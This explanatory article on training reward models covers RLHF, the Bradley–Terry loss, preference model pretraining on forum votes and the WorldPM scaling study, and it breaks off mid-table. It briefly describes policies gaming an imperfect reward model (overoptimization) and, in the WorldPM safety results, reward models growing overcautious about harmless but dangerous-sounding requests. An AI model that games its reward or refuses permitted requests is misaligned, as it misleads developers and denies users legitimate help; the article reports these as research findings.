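# Pretraining reward models and learning from several kinds of reward in language model alignment

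## How a reward model is trained and where it can be improved

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned to predict text. A model that has only learned from web pages will continue a question the way web pages tend to, which may mean adding three more questions. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this gap between predicting text and being useful an objective mismatch. It notes that developers often can't close the gap by writing the user's goal down as something to optimize. For example, nobody has a formula for a funny answer, but most people can say which of two jokes is funnier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from choices like these, fits a reward model to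 them, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on language tasks such as summarizing. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its roots further back, to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail a version for general-purpose chat, which OpenAI used to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. That procedure is a good one to follow step by step.

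### From human choices to a trained model

About 40 contractors did the labeling. They first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This produced a reasonable starting policy. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy because it chooses each next token (a word or a piece of one), based on the prompt and what it has written so far.

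Labelers then ranked between four and nine sampled answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs are not fully independent, because each answer appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training.

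Chaudhari and colleagues give a few reasons for having people rank answers instead of grading them. Ranking takes less effort than giving each answer a precise grade, people do it more consistently, and N answers yield far more comparisons than grades. But reinforcement learning needs a number to maximize, so the reward model converts the comparisons into scores.

In the last stage, the policy generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage uses no human labels. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), while many newer systems use GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. Developers can then repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and training a new reward model on them.

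### The body, the head and the Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models are language models with a different last layer. An ordinary language model computes a long vector of hidden activations at each token, and its last layer turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers remove this layer and put in a small one that outputs a single number. The vector is the representation, the small layer is the reward head, and everything below the head is the body. With a linear head the score is

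r = w · h + b

where h is the representation, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. As *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes, the score comes from the last token of the text. That is the natural place to read it, since the representation at any token depends only on that token and the ones before it, and only the last one can reflect the whole answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes this design as the standard one, with bodies from 350 million parameters to 70 billion. The reward model need not match the policy in size. OpenAI's team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training larger reward models could be unstable.

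The training loss comes from a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry, which turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that answer A, with score r(A), beats answer B, with score r(B), with probability

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]. This is the sigmoid function σ, applied to the difference between the scores. So the score difference is the log-odds that a person prefers A. The Bradley–Terry loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeler actually made:

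loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model assigns a 69% probability to the labeler's choice. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeler had chosen the other answer, the model would have assigned that choice only 31%, and the loss would be about 1.17. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

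The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the labelers' own written answers averaged zero. Both answers in a pair also belong to the same prompt, so the model could add five points to every answer to one prompt and nothing to the answers to another without changing the loss. Training therefore does not directly push the model to give scores that are comparable across prompts.

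### Checking the scores

Reward models are usually tested on pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs kept out of training in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) defines it this way and reports it beside AUROC. Guessing gets 50%. On ordinary preference data, 100% isn't a sensible target because people disagree. The labelers for InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward model that matched every label would be matching a good deal of noise.

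AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits tasks where answers are either right or wrong. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 again meaning chance. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.3 and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) uses AUROC on mathematics problems. The two answers in a pairing there usually belong to different problems, so AUROC also depends on whether scores are comparable across prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss does not enforce this, so a reward model could correctly order every pair of answers to the same problem and still have a mediocre AUROC.

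### Training against an imperfect judge

A policy that simply maximizes the score will find answers that the reward model overrates. The standard defense is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Writing π for the policy, π₀ for the reference, x for the prompt and y for an answer, it is

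KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when they assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Training maximizes the average of r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations often estimate the penalty token by token and apply the reward model's score once, at the end of the answer. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 where the reference gave it 0.25, the log ratio is about 0.69, and with β at 0.1 the penalty for that token reduces the reward by about 0.07.

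According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind that the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. The penalty does not make the reward model itself more accurate.

When the penalty is too weak or training runs too long, the result is overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. This is hard to detect because the score is the measure developers can easily monitor, and it is no longer reliable. In the formal account by Chaudhari and colleagues, RLHF aims to raise the average of an ideal reward that captures what people want, but developers can only confirm that the learned estimate of that reward went up. They may learn little from that increase if the estimate is inaccurate for the answers being scored.

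Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. It draws N answers to a prompt, scores each of them and returns the one with the highest score. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a simple and stable alternative to reinforcement learning. However, it requires N times as much generation for every prompt, and it is still vulnerable to the reward model's errors. As N grows, it becomes more likely that at least one answer is bad in a way the reward model misses.

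### Where the recipe falls short

Good comparisons are expensive. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, a large language model needs thousands to millions of pieces of feedback, collected over several rounds from evaluators who have to learn to apply the same criteria. Even that many labels cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows around 10^450 answers of 100 tokens. That count overstates the difficulty, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish and the reward model's body has already been trained on a lot of language before it sees any comparisons. But many scoring functions still fit the labeled pairs equally well and can score other answers differently, and the labels don't determine which function is right. Preference model pretraining addresses this by adding a stage in which the reward model is trained on much broader data before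 it sees the expensive labels. One source is votes on public forums, which record which of two answers readers liked better and don't have to be paid for.

Each label also carries little information. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, the human comparison records only that the whole solution was worse, and the reward model gives one low score after the last token. The policy has to learn from many such scores which step caused the error. Chaudhari and colleagues call this delayed and sparse feedback, and they expect denser rewards to make training faster and reduce the number of samples it needs. A single score also combines different qualities, so an accurate but rude answer may get the same score as a charming but false one. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as multidimensional but reduced to one number. It adds that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, usually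 cited to justify a single utility score, requires conditions that human preferences mostly fail to meet, because they drift over time, depend on framing and are sometimes circular.

Researchers have responded with more detailed rewards, such as a score for each sentence or step, separate scores for separate qualities, or written criteria that a judge applies one at a time. But Nath and colleagues point out that labels for sentences or tokens often cost more than labels for whole answers. Making the signal more precise can therefore easily worsen the shortage of labels.

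The remaining weakness lies inside the model. The Bradley–Terry loss mentions only scores, and it reaches the representation only by way of the head. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, work out what this means for a single pair. With a linear head, the gradient for the body is

(σ(d) − 1) · (J₁ − J₂)ᵀ w

where d is the score difference, and J₁ and J₂ describe how the representations of the preferred and rejected answers respond to small changes in the body's parameters. The factor σ(d) − 1 measures how wrong the model was; in the example above it is −0.31. The head's weights w then act as a filter. Any change in the representation at right angles to w leaves the score alone, so the loss has no direct opinion about it. Nothing requires the representation halfway through a solution to reflect whether the solution is going well, either, because the head reads only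 the last token.

The size of the update is a separate problem. For the head, it equals the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two representations. Suppose the model is equally wrong about two pairs, both with a score difference of 0.8. If the representations lie 10 units apart in one pair and 0.5 apart in the other, the head's gradient has size 3.1 for the first pair and about 0.16 for the second. For the body, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound, under a smoothness assumption, but it also grows with the distance. The model most needs correction on pairs such as two programs that differ by one wrong character, but their representations may be nearly identical, so the update is small even when the model has ranked them the wrong way around.

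One can instead train the representation directly by adding a loss on the hidden vectors. Nath and colleagues do this with a term that pulls together representations from within a good answer and pushes them away from those of a bad one. In 2024 they wrote that representation learning for aligning language models was "less explored" than pretraining reward models or learning from different types of reward. These three approaches overlap, since training a reward model on millions of forum votes also changes its representations, even without a loss added to shape them.

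## Preference model pretraining at Anthropic, 2021–2022

Preference model pretraining (PMP) began as a way to reduce the number of human labels needed to train a reward model. Askell, Bai and colleagues described it in an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wanted to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and expected to need careful human comparisons, but their first trials suggested that these would be hard to get. Contractors chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn. They preferred a model with 52 billion parameters to one with 200 million 84% of the time, but to one with 13 billion only 55% of the time. The researchers doubted that the two larger models were equally good, and attributed the result to the contractors' short instructions and their incentive to finish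 quickly. If better models need better judges, each label costs more, and a reward model that learns from few labels becomes more valuable.

PMP was their answer. Anthropic's papers call a reward model a "preference model", which is where the name of the method comes from.

### Three stages and eight million pairs

The first stage was ordinary language-model pretraining. Askell and colleagues trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. In the second stage, PMP, they added a reward head to each model and trained it on millions of preference pairs from public websites, using the Bradley–Terry loss. In the third stage, they fine-tuned the models on the comparisons they cared about, typically thousands to tens of thousands of pairs. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was a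 tenth of its pretraining value in PMP and a hundredth in fine-tuning.

Nobody labeled the PMP pairs for this purpose. The researchers worked out which text was better from what users of three websites had already done:

- **Stack Exchange**, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million training pairs. Each answer got a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus one if the person who asked the question had accepted it. Answers with negative votes got −1. The researchers then sampled two answers to the same question with different scores.
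- **Reddit** supplied 1.1 million. Each pair consisted of two comment threads under one post that were identical except for the last comment, and the thread whose last comment had more upvotes counted as better.
- **Wikipedia** supplied 1.4 million. Editors often undo changes with a note that they suspect vandalism. The restored version of the section counted as better and the vandalized one as worse.

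The logarithm in the Stack Exchange score removes small differences in votes. Answers with 6 and 7 upvotes both round to 3, so they can't form a pair. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes and an unaccepted one with 15 both score 4.

The researchers also combined the three sources into a set called the Mix, which has 8.3 million pairs and is about 70% Stack Exchange. They limited the Reddit data to forums they considered good, and left out one where people ask whether they behaved badly, because it overlapped with a moral-judgment dataset the researchers planned to use for testing.

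### Turning a ranking into good and bad labels

The obvious way to use a pair is to train the model to score A above B. Askell and colleagues found that a different format worked better. They called it binarization. If A is better than B, it replaces the one comparison with two:

GOOD:A preferred to BAD:A

BAD:B preferred to GOOD:B

Each comparison pairs two copies of the same text, one with the label GOOD in front and one with BAD, and the model has to score the correctly labeled copy higher. This doubles the number of pairs and removes any direct comparison between A and B. Suppose A is the better text, and the model gives GOOD:A a score of 2, BAD:A a score of 1, BAD:B a score of 5 and GOOD:B a score of 4. Both comparisons are ordered correctly, even though B outscores A under either label. The model therefore has to classify each text as good or bad, but it doesn't have to rank all texts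 on one scale.

Averaged over the fine-tuning datasets, binarized pretraining gave about 5% higher accuracy than ranked pretraining after 500 fine-tuning pairs, and about 2% higher after 5,000, though the results varied a lot between datasets. The advantage of binarized pretraining surprised some of the researchers, understandably, because a reward model is used to produce a ranking. In experiments in the same paper, training on comparisons had also clearly beaten imitating the good examples when the data formed a ranking, but had brought little benefit when the data was simply right or wrong.

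The researchers' explanation was that a ranking learned from one source can interfere with learning a ranking from another. A model trained on Stack Exchange votes learns a detailed order of answers. If people judging summaries care about different things, fine-tuning has to undo part of that order, which the researchers called "unscrambling", before it can teach the new one. Labels that only mark answers as good or bad teach a less detailed order, so fine-tuning has less to undo.

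Anthropic's researchers tested this with made-up data. They put the 676 two-letter combinations of capital letters, from AA to ZZ, in a random order that served as the true ranking. They then made four scrambled rankings by applying 10, 40, 160 and 640 random swaps to the true one. For a fifth dataset, they labeled each combination only as good or bad, depending on whether it was in the top or bottom half of the true ranking. They pretrained a separate model on each dataset, fine-tuned all five on the true ranking, and compared them with a model that had not been pretrained.

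The model needed more fine-tuning data when the pretraining data was more scrambled. Past some level of scrambling, the model did worse with pretraining than without it. The binary labels did about as well as the moderately scrambled ranking with 40 swaps.

This supports the first half of the explanation, that a detailed but wrong ranking can do harm. I give the second half less weight because the binary labels in this test came from the true ranking, so they were all correct for the final task. On real data, the binary labels come from the same forum votes as the ranking and share any flaws in those votes. The test also doesn't measure how far Stack Exchange's order differs from the order that a judge of summaries would choose.

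### Gains with little data and large models

To test whether PMP reduced the number of labels needed for fine-tuning, Askell and colleagues fine-tuned on seven datasets, none of which closely resembles a forum thread. Learn to Summarize contains articles with two summaries each, ranked by trained workers. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a described event. The other five datasets come from a collection called Ethics. Four require a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether an action is morally acceptable or whether a character shows a given trait. The fifth requires judging which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it.

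With 500 fine-tuning pairs, pretraining on the Mix clearly raised average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters. Smaller models did not appear to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. For the 52-billion-parameter model, most of the data savings came below about 10,000 pairs. The paper plots these gains but doesn't give numbers for them in the text. The 5% and 2% above compare two kinds of pretraining, so they don't measure how much PMP improves on no PMP.

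One would expect the gain to shrink if models learn a general sense of quality from forum votes that they would also learn from enough task labels. PMP is still useful because task labels are usually scarce. The researchers also reported that it often improved the models' final accuracy, so it may do more than reduce the need for labels.

The team trained on each source once, in full, and did not test whether more PMP data would help. Larger models fit the held-out forum pairs better, and the improvement was fairly regular, but the 52-billion-parameter model did worse than the trend predicted. The researchers listed too little data as one possible cause, along with unpredictability in the data and badly chosen training settings. Wang and colleagues studied scale in 2025 with WorldPM.

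They also tested each fine-tuned model on examples from the dataset they had fine-tuned it on, so the results can't show whether PMP makes a reward model more reliable on the unfamiliar kinds of answers it has to score once a policy starts to change. They did not train a policy against these reward models either. They argued that a model that can't recognize good outcomes will struggle to produce them, which is plausible but doesn't establish how much a few points of accuracy would improve a policy.

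### What the recipe needed besides preference pairs

PMP with the preference loss alone did not work well. It helped when fine-tuning data was very scarce, but with more data the model ended up worse than one that had skipped the stage. The version that worked added an ordinary language-modeling loss, which trained the model to predict the text of the better sample in each pair:

total loss = λ × preference loss + μ × language-modeling loss

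with both weights set to 1. To find out which part was responsible, Askell and colleagues pretrained on Reddit pairs with the preference loss only, the language-modeling loss only, or both, and compared these with no extra pretraining. Language modeling alone made almost no difference, which makes sense because the model had already read 400 billion tokens. The combination consistently beat all the others.

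They guessed that the preference loss alone lets the model rely on shallow clues, such as the length of a text or how often certain words appear. These clues may predict Reddit upvotes but help little in choosing between summaries. A model that also has to predict the text must keep representations that reflect what the text says. The experiment shows that combining the two losses matters, but it doesn't directly show that shallow clues were the problem. Other researchers later used text losses more generally to shape a reward model's representations.

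In a smaller change, the researchers added a special token to the end of every text and computed the score there. Without this token, the model has to score a text with no indication of whether it is complete, and a few more words can reverse its meaning. For example, adding "for 1995" to "This is excellent advice" turns praise into criticism. The token improved accuracy both with and without PMP.

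The team also tried replacing the worse human-written comment in each Reddit pair with a machine-written one. They fine-tuned a language model of about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better comments, then sampled the replacements from it. Such pairs are easy to make because almost any good piece of human writing can be matched with a model's attempt at the same thing.

Pretraining on these pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag than pretraining on pairs of human comments, and somewhat better to Learn to Summarize. Results on the Ethics datasets were mixed. All the wrong answers in HellaSwag are machine-written, as are many of the summaries in Learn to Summarize, while Ethics contains no machine-written text. The model may therefore have learned to spot machine writing, as the researchers suspected, though they still thought the method deserved more study.

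Anthropic researchers also took reward models that had gone through preference model pretraining on data from different websites, fine-tuned them all on summaries, and combined their scores. This raised accuracy by only about 0.5%.

### Later use in Anthropic's assistant and in Qwen

A year later, PMP was a standard step at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used it for all their reward models, which again ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They kept the same three websites, learning rates and end token, and made only one pass over the data at each stage to limit overfitting.

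Their human data was much larger than the 500 pairs at which PMP had looked most useful. Contractors chose the more helpful of two replies in about 118,000 comparisons and the more harmful one in about 44,000. The Mix, at its 2021 size, would have been about fifty times larger than the two together. For the helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted a rough formula for accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

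where P is the number of parameters and D the number of human comparisons. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling the comparisons adds about one percentage point, roughly as much as making the model four times larger. So human labels kept helping after PMP, if slowly.

Their largest reward model also chose the better answer in 86% of a set of human-written comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 75% for the average person. But every model had gone through PMP, so these results cannot show how much it contributed.

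The Chinese company Alibaba used PMP in 2023 for its Qwen chat models. Its developers started from a pretrained Qwen model, trained it on a large set of comparisons, and then fine-tuned it on better-labeled comparisons of Qwen's own answers. They measured pairwise accuracy after each stage:

| Test set | After PMP | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen helpfulness, answers from before RLHF | 62.68% | 74.78% |
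| Qwen helpfulness, including answers from after RLHF | 61.62% | 69.71% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, base set | 76.52% | 73.98% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, online set | 65.43% | 64.57% |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.60% | 69.99% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 60.05% | 60.10% |
| OpenAI PRM800K (mathematics) | 70.59% | 70.52% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 12 and 8 points on Qwen's own two datasets. Accuracy barely changed on the others, except for a 2.5-point drop on Anthropic's base set. This suggests that the model's general ability to predict preferences came mostly from preference model pretraining (PMP), and that fine-tuning taught it what Alibaba's own annotators preferred.

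The developers did not describe the sources of their PMP data, and Anthropic had already made its helpfulness comparisons public, so the high score of 76.52% may partly reflect training on similar examples. They also gave no results for a reward model fine-tuned without PMP, so the table shows the gain from fine-tuning after PMP but not how much PMP improved the fine-tuned model, which the 2021 experiments had tested.

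### Putting preferences into the policy's own pretraining

PMP is easily confused with the similarly named method in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). PMP produces a better reward model, whereas the 2023 method pretrains the policy itself and needs an existing reward model to do so.

They compared several ways of using the scores, and conditional training did best overall. In this method, the scorer rates each sentence or line of the training documents. Segments whose rating reaches a chosen threshold get a marker meaning "good" in front of them, and the rest get one meaning "bad". The language model then learns to predict the marked-up text as usual. When it generates text, its input starts with the "good" marker. Binarization also puts good and bad labels in front of text, but it trains the model to score whether the label fits, whereas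 conditional training teaches it to write text that fits the label. Conditional training also keeps the bad text that filtering would remove, so the model can still learn facts and language from it.

Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training on small models of 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. To score text for offensive language, they used a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. Samples from an ordinary model averaged 0.0141, about thirteen times the 0.0011 average for the conditionally trained model. The conditionally trained models roughly matched ordinary ones on tests of language understanding but were worse at writing working code.

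They then tested whether the feedback has to be used from the start. They trained models normally on the first 50% or 90% of the data and used the feedback only for the rest. Neither version did as well as the model that used feedback throughout. On avoiding personal information, for example, the model that used conditional training throughout scored 0.0013, while the one that switched to it halfway scored 0.0018 (lower is better).

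This is decent evidence that, at least in small models, it's easier to avoid teaching a bad behavior than to remove it later. But the same scorers supplied the training signal and were used to judge the results, so the models may partly have learned the scorers' errors. The comparison also covers only supervised fine-tuning, because the researchers' runs of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty weren't competitive and they left them out. The method doesn't solve the shortage of human comparisons either, since someone still has to build a scorer good enough to label billions of tokens.

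## WorldPM: pretraining on 15 million pairs of forum answers

Anthropic's researchers had not tested whether preference model pretraining keeps improving with more forum data. Wang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team tested this in WorldPM, published in May 2025. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, roughly 2.6 times as many as Anthropic had taken from that site.

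### Turning votes into pairs

Each answer's score was its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the asker had accepted it. The team sampled two differently scored answers to the same question and counted the higher-scoring one as better. For example, an answer with 12 upvotes and 3 downvotes scores 9, so it beats an accepted answer with 6 upvotes and no downvotes, which scores 7.

Anthropic had rounded its scores so that small differences in votes disappeared, but WorldPM uses pairs that differ by as little as one vote. To test whether such close pairs do harm, Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs that differed by 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more votes. The model trained on the closest pairs scored worst on one collection of tests and best on another. Averaged over five collections, all four models scored within about a point of each other.

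The team described its method as following Anthropic's binary approach, but the paper's loss is the plain Bradley–Terry loss on the two answers, without the language-modeling term that Anthropic's version needed.

Before the large run, the team compared three forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The numbers below are pairwise accuracies in percent. RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB are collections of tests for reward models. One part of PPE uses choices made by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Another part uses questions with known correct answers.

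| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE, human choices | PPE, known answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 62.8 | 62.1 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |

Training on Stack Exchange gave the best results on every collection. The last row is more surprising, because a model trained only on arguments about mathematics did about as well on general chat as one trained on the whole site. Apparently, much of what makes an answer good carries over from one subject to another.

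Votes are an imperfect measure of quality on all of these sites. Stack Exchange lists answers with more votes first by default, so more people see them and vote for them. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that an answer's position can greatly weaken the link between its popularity and its quality. In data from 250 Stack Exchange communities, *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) found that voters tend to prefer an answer once the asker has accepted it, so acceptance probably affects WorldPM's labels by more than the one vote it adds. On Reddit, *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that the first 30% of comments on a post get more upvotes than their extra time online would explain.

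These biases don't explain why Stack Exchange did better, since both sites have them. Wang and colleagues credit its stricter quality control. They also tried cleaning the data with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model, dropping every pair that the model ranked differently from the voters. This raised Quora's RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4, but Stack Exchange's only from 84.4 to 84.9, which fits the idea that Stack Exchange had less to clean.

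The researchers nevertheless argued against filtering, because it teaches the new model the old one's judgments. They preferred to treat the odd votes as genuine preferences. This is hard to accept in full, because their own results show that models trained only on the rejected pairs learned to prefer wrong answers. On the PPE tests with known answers, these models chose the correct answer about 35% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

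### What improved with more data

In the main run, each model trained on the 15 million pairs once. The researchers tracked its Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets, which they divided into three types.

Three sets were adversarial: the worse answer looked good but contained a planted factual error, missed the question or left something out. Loss on these sets fell as a power law for all three model sizes, so each doubling of the data removed about the same percentage of the loss. This is encouraging because a policy trained against a weak reward model tends to produce polished but wrong answers.

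Six sets were objective, covering coding, mathematics, science and instruction following, with answers that can be checked. The 1.5B model did not improve on any of them. The 7B model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Only the 72B model improved consistently on all six. Wang and colleagues call this an emergent ability, though with only three model sizes we can't tell whether it appears suddenly or grows gradually between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

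The remaining three sets were subjective. Their labels came from Chatbot Arena users, from the trained annotators of a dataset called HelpSteer2, and from GPT-4. More forum data did not lower the loss on any of them at any model size, and sometimes raised it.

Safety tests, reported separately, gave mixed results. The larger models learned to handle harmful requests and then leveled off, but late in training they became worse on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers suspect that the models grew more cautious, for example about a question on video game weapons whose answer could also reveal something about real ones.

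### The sudden drop near 12.6 million pairs

For most of the 72B run, training loss fell slowly and smoothly. At about 12.6 million pairs it dropped abruptly, and the gradients briefly became much larger. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences.

That is a hypothesis. The model saw each pair only once, so it can't have improved by memorizing repeated pairs. But the drop could also come from a change in the data at that point or from unstable training. Repeating the run with the pairs in a different order would help separate these explanations, but the researchers report no such run.

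As a rough check, we can look at another experiment, in which they fine-tuned copies of the 72B model saved after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. If the model had learned something important at 12.6 million, the 15-million copy should be clearly better than the 10-million one. They reported substantial gains by 5 million pairs and further, uneven gains after that, but no jump between 10 and 15 million. The model may still have formed a new representation, but these results give little reason to think it made much practical difference.

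### Can style explain the flat results?

The researchers' main explanation for the subjective results is that WorldPM's judgments gradually stop depending on style, while those of the people and models who labeled the tests still do. The first part is well supported. On Stack Exchange, longer answers tend to get slightly more votes, so a model can do fairly well early in training by favoring length. Early in training, WorldPM was right on 82% of the held-out forum pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. A model that always chose the longer answer would have scored 100% and 0%, so WorldPM was already using other information. As training continued, its accuracy stayed about the same when voters preferred the longer answer and slowly rose when they preferred the shorter one.

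This improvement can lower a model's score on a test where the labelers liked long answers. To correct for that, Wang and colleagues adapted a method from Chatbot Arena. For answers A and B they computed

R = αD + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + β₃Z₃ + β₄Z₄

where D is the difference between the reward model's two scores, and the Z terms are the differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. Each Z is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum, and then normalized. With 300 tokens in A and 100 in B, the length term starts as 200/400, or 0.5. The researchers then chose the weights α and β that best predicted the test labels when R replaced the ordinary score difference. Every reward model thus gets the best available adjustment for the labelers' taste in style, and the comparison between models depends more on content. For the uncorrected version they set all the β weights to zero.

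The correction changed the results considerably on the labels from Chatbot Arena and GPT-4. It mattered more for larger models and longer training, as expected if the explanation is right. With the correction, the 72B model generally beat the 7B model, though it still did slightly worse on GPT-4's labels. So style seems to have hidden some of the benefit of a larger model.

But the corrected loss still did not fall with more training data, and the researchers say they don't know why. The results on HelpSteer2, which were also flat, are especially hard to explain by style. The correction made little difference on its labels, which suggests that its annotators weren't much swayed by length or formatting.

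Noisy labels are another possible explanation. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, a user asked whether a + c always divides b + d when a divides b and c divides d. It doesn't, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The user preferred an answer with a false proof to one with this counterexample. WorldPM scored the false proof at −1.84 and the counterexample at 0.76, so the test counted its correct judgment as an error. Some labels may not come from ordinary users. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used a set of 10,000 examples that Arena, the company that runs the website, had flagged as bot-made or adversarial.

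Noise limits how well any model can do, but WorldPM's early model had not reached that limit. The 7B model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs matched 62.8% of the Chatbot Arena choices, while a model of the same size trained on 800,000 ordinary preference pairs matched about 66%. The first model could therefore have learned more about these choices than it did from the forum votes.

Part of the difference probably comes from real disagreement about what makes an answer good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements between annotators come from things like vague tasks and answer style rather than simple noise. Qwen's model card, *WorldPM-72B*, gives the related explanation that subjective scores average over many qualities, and that WorldPM may get better at predicting some while getting worse at others.

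The researchers saw something like this when they used WorldPM for best-of-N sampling, with 256 answers per prompt. As pretraining went on, WorldPM chose shorter answers. Its results on Arena Hard, where an AI judge is told to value concise answers, kept improving until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge has no such instruction, the 72B model did best after 0.6 million pairs.

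WorldPM's clearest gains from scale are on questions with checkable answers, where developers can increasingly use a program or a reference answer instead of a reward model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. For subjective tasks, where reward models are still hard to replace, they expect better annotation to help more than additional forum data.

### Fine-tuning with 7,000 to 800,000 labels

Pretraining may still help with subjective tasks even if scores are flat before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning could make use of what the model has learned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned WorldPM and ordinary Qwen2.5 models on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and RLHFlow (800,000). Unlike Anthropic, they tested the models on examples from outside the fine-tuning datasets.

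The paper reports its gains as percentages of the starting score. For the 7B model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning tests rose from 88.02% to 96.44%, a gain of 8.4 percentage points that the paper reports as 9.57%. The table below gives the 72B model's accuracies with the style correction, first without WorldPM and then with it.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
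| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena choices | 64.76 → 66.68 | 65.12 → 66.94 | 68.14 → 68.93 |
| Code, RM-Bench | 60.75 → 69.30 | 67.32 → 70.18 | 72.15 → 73.46 |
| Mathematics, PPE | 69.94 → 77.17 | 72.77 → 78.16 | 79.36 → 83.01 |
| Mathematics, RM-Bench | 72.78 → 77.69 | 73.72 → 77.79 | 87.81 → 86.20 |
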